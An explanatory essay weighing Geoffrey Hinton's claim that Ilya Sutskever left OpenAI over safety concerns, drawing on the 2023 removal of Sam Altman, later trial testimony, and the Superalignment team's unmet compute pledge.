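# Hinton's claim that Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI over safety concerns

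## What Hinton said and how his argument works

In June 2025 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* that his former student Ilya Sutskever had left OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, because of safety concerns. Hinton added that he had no inside information. Sutskever had announced his departure in May 2024, six months after he and three other directors briefly removed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Hinton's remark combines three questions that may have different answers: whether Sutskever cared about safety, whether OpenAI neglected it, and whether that neglect is why he left.

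### The people and the dates

Hinton did much of the neural network research that led to modern AI, most of it at the University of Toronto. *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025), from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, reports that he joined Google in 2013, left in 2023 and has campaigned on the dangers of AI since. Sutskever was his doctoral student. In 2012 Hinton, Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky built AlexNet, a network that recognised objects in photographs far better than earlier programs, and Google then bought the small company they had formed. Fortune (2023) reported that Sutskever left Google in 2015, at Elon Musk's urging, to co-found OpenAI. He became its chief scientist and sat on its board.

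That board had unusual power. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit arm with capped returns for investors, but the nonprofit's directors kept control of both and could dismiss the chief executive. *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman* (Hetzner, 2024) describes this structure and the events on the first three dates below.

- 17 November 2023: the board dismisses Altman with Sutskever's vote. Sutskever publicly regrets it three days later, and Altman is back within five days.
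- 14 May 2024: Sutskever announces that he is leaving OpenAI.
- 19 June 2024: he announces a new company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy.
- 8 October 2024: Hinton wins the Nobel Prize in Physics and says he is proud that a student of his fired Altman.
- 16 June 2025: *The Diary of a CEO* releases its interview with Hinton.

### The podcast exchange

The host, Steven Bartlett, brought up Sutskever about half an hour into the interview, just after Hinton had complained that AI companies do little work on safety because it earns them nothing. Bartlett said there had been "lots of conversation" around the idea that Sutskever left over safety, and that Sutskever had gone on to found an AI safety company. Hinton said yes to both. When Bartlett asked why he thought Sutskever had left, Hinton replied almost in the host's own words: "I think he left because he had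 safety concerns." The sentence is the same in transcripts from The Singju Post (2025) and Metacast (*Godfather of AI*, 2025).

Bartlett asked, "Really?" Hinton explained that he still has lunch with Sutskever when Sutskever visits Toronto, where his parents live. Hinton said he had "no inside information" about the events at OpenAI because Sutskever never discusses them at these lunches. But he said that he knows Sutskever very well and that Sutskever is "genuinely concerned with safety," and concluded, "So I think that's why he left."

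Hinton said that Sutskever has "a good moral compass" and that Musk has none. Asked whether Altman has one, he declined to comment because he did not know Altman. Bartlett then raised what it implied about OpenAI that a good man had left, and Hinton agreed that this gives "some reason to believe that there's a problem there". He did go on to comment on Altman, recalling that some years ago Altman was saying something that amounted to "this stuff will probably kill us all", and now was telling people not to worry too much. Hinton suspected that the pursuit of money was behind the change, and when Bartlett suggested power, he amended this to a combination of the two.

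A few minutes later Bartlett returned to Sutskever and this time stated the motive as fact. He found it haunting that the main force behind GPT-2, an early language model, had "left the company because of safety reasons", and supposed that Sutskever knew something about what might happen next. Hinton said he was "fairly sure", without knowing "the precise details", that OpenAI had indicated it would spend a significant fraction of its compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models) on safety research, and had then reduced that fraction. "I think that's one of the things that happened," he said. Bartlett said this had been in the press. Hinton did not correct Bartlett's premise or respond to the suggestion that Sutskever knew something.

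### The argument in three premises

What Hinton said aloud has a single step: Sutskever cares about safety, so safety is why he left. That does not follow, since people who care about safety also leave jobs for other reasons. If one adds the later remark about compute, and an assumption that Hinton left unspoken, there is an argument worth testing:

1. Sutskever sincerely cares about safety.
2. OpenAI cut the resources it had promised for safety.
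3. Someone like that, in that position, would leave for that reason.

Hinton is a good witness to Sutskever's sincerity, the only one of the three premises for which his word is useful evidence. Sincerity shows in what a person says in private and does over many years, sometimes against his own interest, and a former supervisor who still meets him for lunch has seen more of this than most. But Hinton is also a friend and admirer, and he told Bartlett that he himself had recognised only a few years earlier that AI might soon outgrow human control, so much of their long acquaintance predates his own interest in the subject.

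Hinton's friendship with Sutskever has no bearing on whether OpenAI cut the resources. To settle that, one would want the terms of the company's promise and some record of what its safety researchers received, or testimony from those researchers. Hinton had only the information available to any newspaper reader, and he said openly that he didn't know the details.

The main weakness in Hinton's argument is the premise that someone concerned about safety would leave because of it. Sutskever had tried and failed to remove his chief executive, which is a reason to leave even a company that spends generously on safety. He may also have wanted to build something of his own. Concern about safety can also be a reason to stay, because a chief scientist who dislikes his company's course loses most of his influence over it when he leaves. If Hinton is right about him, Sutskever was presumably concerned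 about safety throughout his years at OpenAI, so that concern alone does not explain why he left when he did. Explaining the timing would require an account from Sutskever or someone he confided in at the time, and Hinton had just said that Sutskever does not discuss OpenAI with him.

Hinton also cares about safety and also left a large AI company, but later in the same interview he told Bartlett that his main reason for leaving Google was that he was 75 and wanted to retire. He chose the exact moment so that he could talk freely about AI safety at a conference. In December 2025 he gave Zhao (2025) much the same account: he had always planned to retire at 75, and only the timing had to do with speaking out. Someone who reasoned from Hinton's character as he reasoned from Sutskever's would have wrongly concluded that he decided to leave Google over safety.

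### Three worries under one phrase

"Safety concerns" can mean at least three things in this story, and Hinton moved between them without saying so.

One kind of safety concern is the worry that advanced AI may escape human control. Sutskever himself seems to use "safety" in this sense. When he founded SSI, GZERO Media reported, he said he meant "safe like nuclear safety" and not "trust and safety", the industry's name for work such as dealing with abusive content. Hinton's remark that Sutskever is genuinely concerned also reads most naturally as a reference to this worry. But a person can hold it at any AI company, and Sutskever took it with him to the next one, so it may explain why he works on safety but cannot on its own explain why he stopped doing so at OpenAI.

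Another worry is that OpenAI devoted too few resources to preventing such an outcome. Hinton's remark about compute is an example. This would be a complaint about OpenAI as an employer, which the company could have addressed by allotting more chips.

The last worry is that Altman could not be trusted with the technology. Shortly before Altman's removal in 2023, Sutskever told three board members that he did not think Altman was "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI", according to an article in The Atlantic excerpted in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI system about as capable as a person across most intellectual tasks. More compute for safety research would not have resolved this worry. It is also the hardest of the three to distinguish from an ordinary falling-out between executives, because a director may distrust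 his chief executive's honesty in general and see dangerous AI as only the most serious case where it matters. Hinton declined to judge Altman's character and then questioned his motives, so it is unclear whether Hinton had this worry in mind when he spoke of Sutskever's reasons.

### What "left because" means

The reason a person gives for leaving a company often differs from the cause, meaning the thing without which they would have stayed. This is because people who leave have reasons to be polite, and sometimes do not fully know their own motives.

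Sutskever did not mention safety as a grievance in his stated reasons for leaving. In his farewell post he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that is "both safe and beneficial", and that he was going to a project that meant a great deal to him personally. Fortune (2024) took this to suggest that he was not leaving over safety. TIME contrasted his praise for the leadership with the more pessimistic views of other safety-focused staff who left around the same time. Under oath in October 2025 he spoke of "a big new vision", as quoted in CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*. None of this refutes Hinton's claim, which is about what caused Sutskever to leave.

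Hinton is right if Sutskever would have stayed had OpenAI's safety work satisfied him, even if other things also pushed him to leave. If Sutskever would have left anyway, he had safety concerns but did not leave because of them.

Whether Sutskever would have stayed if OpenAI had done more on safety depends on when the change is made. If OpenAI had given its safety researchers all they asked for only in the spring of 2024, after the failed removal of Altman, Sutskever might well have left anyway, since his position would have been no easier. If OpenAI's safety work had satisfied him from early 2023, there may have been no attempt to remove Altman and no broken relationship. Safety concerns could therefore have caused his departure indirectly, by leading to that attempt. Whether they did depends on why Sutskever wanted Altman gone.

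### The circle

In the exchange about a "problem there", Hinton inferred Sutskever's motive from his character, reasoning that a man who cares this much must have left over safety. Bartlett then took the departure of such a good man as a sign that something was wrong at OpenAI, and Hinton agreed. But the departure is evidence of a safety problem only if Sutskever left over safety, and the only support for that so far was his character. Citing the problem at OpenAI as proof of his motive would therefore be circular.

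A weaker inference is sound. Even without knowing Sutskever's motive, one may think that a safety-minded scientist is more likely to leave a careless company than a careful one, so his departure is some evidence of carelessness. The strength of that evidence depends on how far apart the two probabilities are. For example, if he had a 0.6 probability of leaving a careless company and a 0.2 probability of leaving a careful one (both numbers are invented), his departure would raise a 50% suspicion of carelessness to 75%. But after a failed attempt to oust the chief executive, he was likely to leave in either case. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the suspicion would rise only to about 53%. Hinton's phrase "some reason" is about right if "some" is taken to mean "a little". The compute cut is better evidence about OpenAI because people can check it without knowing what Sutskever was thinking.

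### Hinton's other remarks

Hinton had taken Sutskever's side before the podcast. In June 2024, about a month after the resignation, he told Bloomberg that people interested in safety, like Sutskever, had wanted significant resources spent on it and that people interested in profits, like Altman, had not. Hetzner quoted the remark, which Hinton did not qualify with "I think" or a disclaimer. Hinton was describing a dispute over resources, and he did not say that it was why Sutskever left.

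In October 2024, at a press briefing on his Nobel Prize, Hinton said he was particularly proud that one of his students had fired Altman. Asked to explain, he said Altman had turned out over time to be "much less concerned with safety than with profits" (Hetzner, 2024, *New Nobel Prize winner, AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton, says he’s proud*). Sutskever, the student, had by then publicly regretted the firing. Two months later Hinton backed Musk's lawsuit against Altman (Fortune, 2025), although he no longer considered Musk a friend.

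Hinton had held a similar view for a year before the podcast, so he did not improvise it to please the host. But he was hardly a neutral observer, because he had already taken a public position on what divided Sutskever from Altman, and his explanation of the departure fits that position. In 2025 he was, if anything, more careful than before to admit what he did not know.

### How the claim travelled

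Retellings lost much of that care, starting with the programme's own trailer and episode notes. In the trailer that opens the episode, as transcribed by Metacast, the producers cut from Hinton's praise for Sutskever's part in ChatGPT to the words "and I think he left because he had safety concerns", leaving out the sentence about inside information. In the episode notes, The Diary Of CEO's *Godfather of AI*, they titled the chapter "Student Leaving OpenAI Over Safety Concerns", without even the "I think". They also wrote that Hinton left Google to warn people about AI, which is not quite what he told Bartlett.

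Summify's *Godfather of AI*, an automatic summary of the episode, says Sutskever left OpenAI "citing safety concerns". That differs from Hinton's claim about why he left, and it is false of Sutskever's farewell post, which cited no such concerns. Hinton's Nobel remarks had been misreported in a similar way. He gave Altman's preference for profits as the reason for his own jibe, but a Windows Central headline had him claiming it was Sutskever's reason for firing Altman.

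## Was the 2023 attempt to remove Altman about safety?

Hinton's claim sounds plausible partly because many people believe Sutskever had already tried to remove Altman over safety. Four days after the podcast came out, Fortune (2025) repeated the common account that Altman was fired over worries about his leadership and his communication with the board, "particularly regarding AI safety". If that account is right, Sutskever's resignation six months after the firing looks like part of the same protest.

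Better evidence has since come from Sutskever's sworn testimony. Elon Musk sued OpenAI, alleging that it had improperly turned a charity into a business, and lawyers in that case questioned Sutskever about the firing in a deposition on 1 October 2025 and at the trial in Oakland on 11 May 2026.

### The memos

Sutskever first talked about Altman with OpenAI's three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. He said in the deposition that one of them, most likely D'Angelo, then asked whether he had screenshots to support what he was telling them. He put together a 52-page memo and on the first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of pitting them against one another. When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever answered, "Termination." He sent the memo as a disappearing email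 because he feared a leak, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions with the directors "disappear".

Most of the screenshots, and possibly all of them, came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, as did some of the stories. For example, Sutskever wrote that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after talking to another executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. Asked why he had not spoken to the people he named in the memo, he said, "It didn't occur to me." Murati testified that Altman was "creating chaos" and had at times deceived her, but also that she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification for his removal, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief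 says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

In April 2026 The New Yorker reported that Sutskever's memos ran to roughly seventy pages. The 52-page count is probably lower because it covers only one court exhibit, the memo about Altman. Sutskever also sent the directors a similar memo about Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. If the magazine counted both, the Brockman memo would be about 18 pages long, but this is a guess. Molo apparently could not have checked it, since he had to ask Sutskever whether a copy of the Brockman memo still existed.

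Sutskever also said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, since November 2022 or earlier. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) goes further than the deposition, in which he rejected even the word "planning" because removal had not seemed feasible. It became feasible when several directors left in quick succession and those who remained were no longer mostly friends of Altman. His wish to remove Altman therefore predates most of the events that people use to explain it. In November 2022, OpenAI had not yet promised compute to its safety researchers, and GPT-4 Turbo, the model behind the one safety complaint known in any detail, was a year from release.

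### GPT-4 Turbo and the Deployment Safety Board

In the published excerpts of the deposition, the lawyers discuss only one safety-related item in the memo, which Sutskever headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". The DSB was the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed new models before release, and Jason was Jason Kwon, a lawyer who had joined OpenAI as general counsel. Sutskever accused Altman of telling Murati that the legal department saw no need for the DSB to review GPT-4 Turbo, when Kwon had said no such thing.

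OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever what he knew about this firsthand. He had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. On whether Altman had supported or opposed a review, he said, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it." He had thought he knew at the time, but only through "secondhand knowledge". He said he had not since learned any facts that changed his view, but had learned how important firsthand knowledge is in such matters.

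Murati was in a better position to know than Sutskever because she had heard Altman's remark herself. In video testimony shown to the jury in May 2026, she said that Altman had told her the legal department considered a review unnecessary, that she had then checked with Kwon, and that Altman's statement was not true. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* reports that *The New Yorker* identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

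If Murati is right, Altman misreported a lawyer's opinion about a safety procedure. That is more serious than a lie about a budget, because it could keep a model from being sent for review. But it does not show that the model skipped its review or was dangerous, and Murati described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related".

### Evidence for a safety motive

At the time, Sutskever did connect Altman's conduct with the dangers of AI. He told fellow directors that Altman should not have his finger on the button for AGI. Silicon UK's *Shear Takes Over As OpenAI Interim Chief, Promises Independent Probe* relays two more reports from the days after the firing. The Information reported that Sutskever had told staff that Altman's behaviour undermined the board's ability to supervise AI development. Bloomberg, citing a single unnamed source, reported that Altman and the board had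 disagreed about safety, commercialisation and the speed of the work.

The New Yorker's investigation, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, revived this reading. According to Tech Brew's summary, the allegations behind the firing were that Altman had misrepresented facts to the directors and deceived them about safety protocols. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes a line saying that some directors took the documents as proof that a man entrusted with humanity's future "could not be trusted".

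Farrow and Marantz also drew on more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who had led safety work at OpenAI before he left to co-found its rival Anthropic. Their phrase "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations" refers to what both men wrote. Amodei's notes don't show what motivated Sutskever, and the two were not allies. Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired, and Sutskever complained in the memo that Altman had neither accepted nor rejected these conditions. Sutskever said in the deposition that Altman should have rejected them outright.

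WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that Sutskever explained his vote at the trial by saying that an "environment where executives don't have the correct information" does not help anyone "reach any grand goal". Reuters reported that he counted safe AGI among these goals. This is weaker support for a safety motive than it may seem, because misinformed executives would be just as bad for a company trying to cure cancer. Safe AGI is relevant here because it was OpenAI's goal.

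Two other parts of his testimony fit badly with the idea that he led a safety faction on the board. In October 2023 Toner published a paper that implied some criticism of OpenAI's safety policy and praised Anthropic. Sutskever considered this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported removing her from the board. On the weekend after the firing, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. By his account, he was "very unhappy about it" and the others were a lot more supportive. He may have doubted that Anthropic was any safer, but someone whose main aim was to put more cautious people in charge of AGI had some reason to be interested in the merger.

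### Evidence for a dispute about honesty

Everyone who officially explained the firing gave a reason other than safety. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications". The next morning, OpenAI staff received a message saying the decision had nothing to do with the company's "financial, business, safety or security/privacy practice", according to a New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald.

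Emmett Shear, whom the directors hired as interim chief executive that weekend, said he had checked the board's reasoning before he accepted. The board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety", Shear (2023) wrote on X, and its reasoning was "completely different from that". He had publicly supported a slowdown in advanced AI, as Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023) noted, so he had little reason to hide a safety motive. But he was trying to calm employees and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and he had been in the job for less than a day. His denial of a "specific disagreement" doesn't rule out a more general worry about safety, but the phrase "completely different" makes that reading less likely.

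The law firm WilmerHale, hired in December 2023 by a committee of the reconstituted board, conducted the fullest inquiry. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including one with Sutskever. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, they found that the decision to dismiss Altman resulted from a "loss of trust" between him and the directors, not from concerns about "product safety or security" or "the pace of development". They found that the board's statement about candour accurately described its reasons. They also found that the directors had been entitled to dismiss him but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

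OpenAI released only this summary, not the full report, as OODA Loop (2024) noted, and the client was a company that had already taken Altman back. "Product safety" is also a narrow phrase, since a chatbot can be safe to use even if its maker is developing AGI recklessly. The finding about pace is harder to dismiss, because people supposed the two sides had been fighting about the speed of development.

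Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats when Altman returned, so they had strong reason to object if the investigators had left out the real issue. Their joint statement, printed in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024), complained of "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight". They disagreed with WilmerHale much more about how bad Altman's conduct was than about what kind of conduct it was.

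Toner said much the same at the trial. She testified that the board's decision began when Sutskever came to her with his concerns, and that there was "no one single cause". *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes her as describing a pattern related to Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight. In a longer answer, quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, she also cited his manipulation of board processes and the complaints of two senior managers. Toner worked on the risks of emerging technology at Georgetown University, so she was perhaps the director most likely to have named AI safety if that had been the reason.

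In *OpenAI #12*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls the claim that the attempt was about safety a false narrative, spread largely by Altman's allies to discredit people who worry about AI. Mowshowitz worries about AI himself, so he also has a stake in the dispute.

Sutskever also had a more personal grievance. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that OpenAI reduced his responsibilities about a month before the firing, which reflected friction with Altman and Brockman, and that he later appealed to the board. Some of the friction concerned the role of Jakub Pachocki, a researcher who had helped oversee GPT-4. Sutskever wrote in the memo that Altman had been "undermining Ilya" and "pitting Jakub against Ilya", and he said in the deposition that Altman had told the two of them conflicting things about how the company would be run. He was therefore a party to one of the disputes he was documenting.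 The grievance cannot have given him the idea of removing Altman, which he had already held for a year, but it may have made him keener to act on it.

### Distrust as a safety concern

Honesty and safety were more closely connected at OpenAI than the official denials suggest. The directors had power over the chief executive so that they could keep commercial pressure from overriding the mission. But the independent directors did not work at OpenAI and relied on Altman to tell them what was happening there, and they could not stop a dangerous release that they did not know about.

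McCauley testified at the trial that she was concerned Altman was not forthcoming enough for the company's unusual structure to function, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. In testimony reported by Piedmont Exedra, she said doubts about the board's oversight were growing just as the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Altman had not told the directors about the decision to launch ChatGPT in 2022, and Toner found out only after an employee asked another director whether the board knew. Even if ChatGPT was not dangerous, it would be a problem for the board to learn about a far more capable system in the same way.

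So a director can want to remove a chief executive for safety reasons without believing that any existing model is dangerous or disagreeing with him about how to test one. Similarly, the owners of a nuclear power station can replace a manager who misreports an inspection without first finding a crack in the reactor. On this view, Shear and WilmerHale could be right that no dispute about safety led to the firing, even if Sutskever thought Altman was too dishonest to be in charge of AGI.

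This supports the worry that Altman could not be trusted with the technology, but not the complaint about resources that Hinton mentioned. It is also hard to say how much safety added to Sutskever's distrust. Much of what he is known to have put in the memo, such as the conflicting promises and the executives set against each other, would be a reason to dismiss the head of a company that had nothing to do with AI. *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that Sutskever said at the trial that he voted as he did because of longstanding concerns about Altman's truthfulness and management style. The prospect of AGI would have made those faults more alarming to him, perhaps enough to make him act, but he seems to have objected to them in their own right.

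### Altman's reply and Sutskever's reversal

Altman denies being dishonest. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the jury the day after Sutskever testified. Bret Taylor, who now chairs OpenAI's board, testified that Altman had been "forthright with me and the other board members". The verdict did not settle whether Altman had been dishonest, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits of his complaint (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

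Under oath, Sutskever said he changed sides because of what would probably happen to OpenAI, and he did not withdraw what he had written about Altman. The reversal can look like a retraction because he publicly expressed regret and threatened to quit unless the board resigned, as Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*. He had expected employees not to feel strongly either way. When they revolted, he signed the letter calling for Altman's return to try to save the company, which he called a "Hail Mary", according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case*. "I felt like I put my life into it," he said of OpenAI, "and I didn't want it to be destroyed." He did criticize the board, saying it had rushed the process, lacked experience and taken poor legal advice.

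One could defend Sutskever's reversal on safety grounds. Microsoft had offered to hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues, who would then have continued their work without a nonprofit board overseeing them. Sutskever is not reported to have made this argument, and he spoke mostly about his attachment to OpenAI. During the crisis the executives told the directors that the company would not survive without Altman, and Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever said in the deposition that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that at that point his answer was "definitely" no. He voted to reinstate Altman, but the two remained estranged.

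## Did OpenAI neglect its safety team, and did others leave over it?

Sutskever turned his research to safety four months before he voted to remove Altman. On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment (the work of making AI systems follow human intentions). The team was to learn how to control superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system much more capable than people at almost everything. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever wrote that such a system could arrive within the decade, that it might lead to human extinction, and that they had no way to control it.

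Sutskever had made this problem his "core research focus", according to the announcement. That is good evidence for Hinton's first premise, that Sutskever sincerely cares about safety, because OpenAI's chief scientist could have worked on almost anything. A former employee told *The New Yorker* that Sutskever had once considered catastrophic risks remote, but grew more worried as he came to think AGI was near. The employee recalled him telling staff at a meeting that within a few years nearly everyone at OpenAI would have to work on safety. At the trial in May 2026, WIRED reported, Sutskever said the team had been doing OpenAI's most important work "for the long term". He was praising his own team, and he now runs a company devoted to the same problem, but the remark is consistent with his decision to focus his research on it in 2023.

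### What OpenAI promised

Hinton's second premise is that OpenAI cut the resources it had promised for safety. It had pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. Farrow and Marantz put the pledge's potential value at more than a billion dollars. Leike was pleased at the time, writing on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount" (quoted in AIwire, *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI*, 2023).

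OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023 to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment. It said it expected "many teams to contribute", so the promise did not guarantee the Superalignment team all of that compute. If OpenAI's total compute later doubled, the promised amount would be only 10% of the new total.

The schedule was even vaguer. In May 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that, according to a person familiar with the team's work, OpenAI never set clear metrics for calculating the share. The team did not know whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and then the bulk in the fourth. To compare these schedules, suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year.

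| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% a year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 1% a year, then the bulk | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |
| 2% a year, then the bulk | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |

Under the most generous reading of OpenAI's pledge, the researchers would get a fifth of the machines for all four years. Under the other readings, they would get a quarter as much compute, equal to a fifth of one year's capacity, over the same four years. By mid-May 2024, ten months after the announcement, OpenAI would have owed them about 17% of a year's capacity under the most generous reading. It would have owed about 4% if the smaller total was spread evenly at 5% a year, and less than 2% if most of it was to come at the end.

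Leaving most of the compute to the end would have suited the team's plan, though it sounds like an excuse. Leike and Sutskever wanted to first build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work, so they would have needed most of the chips late.

### What the team received

About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that OpenAI never allocated the promised compute. The team received far less through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could also ask for extra capacity, known as "flex" compute, but the sources said OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Murati was among those who decided on the requests. In December 2023 the team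 published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources agreed that the team never had anything close to 20%. That breaks the promise if it meant 20% every year, but if it meant 5% a year, the team could have received its full share and still been nowhere near 20%. According to Tech Brew's summary, *The New Yorker* reported in 2026 that the team got only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware. Farrow and Marantz attributed the percentages to four people who had worked on the team or closely with it.

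If the team was due 5% a year, it would have received between a fifth and two fifths of that. The shortfall may have been somewhat smaller, because the 1% to 2% appears to be a share of all OpenAI's compute, which had probably grown since July 2023. But even if the total had doubled, the team's share would have equalled only 2% to 4% of the July 2023 amount. OpenAI was on schedule only if it had planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year.

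There is little sign that OpenAI had such a plan. According to Farrow and Marantz, when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If she had expected the chips to arrive in 2026, she would more likely have told him to wait. OpenAI then disbanded the team more than two years before the fourth year was due to begin. It could still keep the promise through other teams by the July 2027 deadline.

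The evidence for the shortage has some weaknesses. Most of the sources are anonymous, and since the team had only about 25 members at the end, some of the people who spoke to *The New Yorker* may also have spoken to Kahn. Researchers at AI companies usually want more chips than they get, and Kahn did not report how often OpenAI refused other teams' requests. OpenAI disputes the researchers' belief that it reserved better hardware for profitable work. But it did not respond to Kahn's questions, though it was in the best position to correct his account.

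The trial added little about compute. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, as quoted in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the jurors deliberated for less than two hours. Their verdict was based on Musk's delay in suing and did not settle whether OpenAI had neglected safety.

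### Whether "reduced" is the right word

Hinton was right that OpenAI promised a significant fraction of its compute and that its researchers got much less. But his word "reduced" suggests that they had the larger share at first and then lost it. Kahn's sources contradict this, so on this point Hinton's account is more favorable to OpenAI than the evidence supports.

The team's compute may still have been reduced in another way. Five of the sources said that the team's problems with compute worsened after the failed removal of Altman in November 2023. Another disputed this and said that the team had been short of compute from the start. Both accounts could be true if the team had too little at first and even less later.

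Hinton's explanation works better if the compute shortage began in the summer of 2023, while Sutskever was leading the team, but only one anonymous source says it did. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to get compute for it, and that he had no part in its work after November. If the shortage became serious only then, it was probably partly a result of his loss of influence, so it doesn't explain his break with Altman well. It could have added to his reasons for not coming back, but he was no longer the one asking for chips.

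### Why Leike and Kokotajlo left

Leike confirmed he was leaving in the same week as Sutskever. He gave his reasons in a series of posts on 17 May 2024, the day the team was dissolved, according to the timeline in *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities" for some time, and that they had reached a "breaking point". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes him as writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

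Leike also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for several months and had sometimes struggled for compute. More compute for his own team would not have satisfied him, because he also thought OpenAI should spend much more effort on security, monitoring and the effects of AI on society, among other things. He had complained about the company's priorities before he left. Farrow and Marantz quote an email he sent to board members after the release of GPT-4, which said that OpenAI put product and revenue first, AI capabilities second and safety third.

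Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, quit in April 2024, before either of the team's leaders. He told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". His complaint about leadership is closer to Sutskever's distrust of Altman than to a dispute over chips. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that his doubts had begun before November 2023. The removal of three directors who focused on AGI safety then "sort of sealed the deal", although he had no access to what was happening behind the scenes.

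Kokotajlo also told Goldman that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety were still at OpenAI in August 2024. He described the departures as uncoordinated, with people "individually giving up". He suspected that many of those who left shared his view that OpenAI was close to AGI and not ready for it. But he could not speak for all of them, and his count does not establish why most of them left.

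Rosie Campbell, who joined OpenAI's AGI readiness team in 2021, explained at the trial why she left. She had watched the company become less interested in research and more in commercial products. When OpenAI dissolved her team in late 2024, it offered the members a chance to find other jobs there, Piedmont Exedra reported, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted.

Leike and Kokotajlo took a financial risk by speaking out. Kahn reported that OpenAI made departing employees sign an agreement not to criticise it, and that those who refused or broke the agreement could lose equity they had already earned. Altman said he had not known about the equity provision, was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never enforced it. Still, people who criticise a company under such terms probably mean what they say, and we can't assume that those who stayed silent were content.

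### OpenAI's answer

Altman first replied to Leike in a short post, quoted in the forum thread *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*. He agreed that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" and promised to do it. On 18 May he and Brockman published a longer statement, which Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) presented as a response to Leike's criticism. They thanked Leike, said there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI, and called for rigorous testing, strong security and a "very tight feedback loop". Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* took this to mean that they preferred testing real products to anticipating a hypothetical future AI, and Kahn read it similarly.

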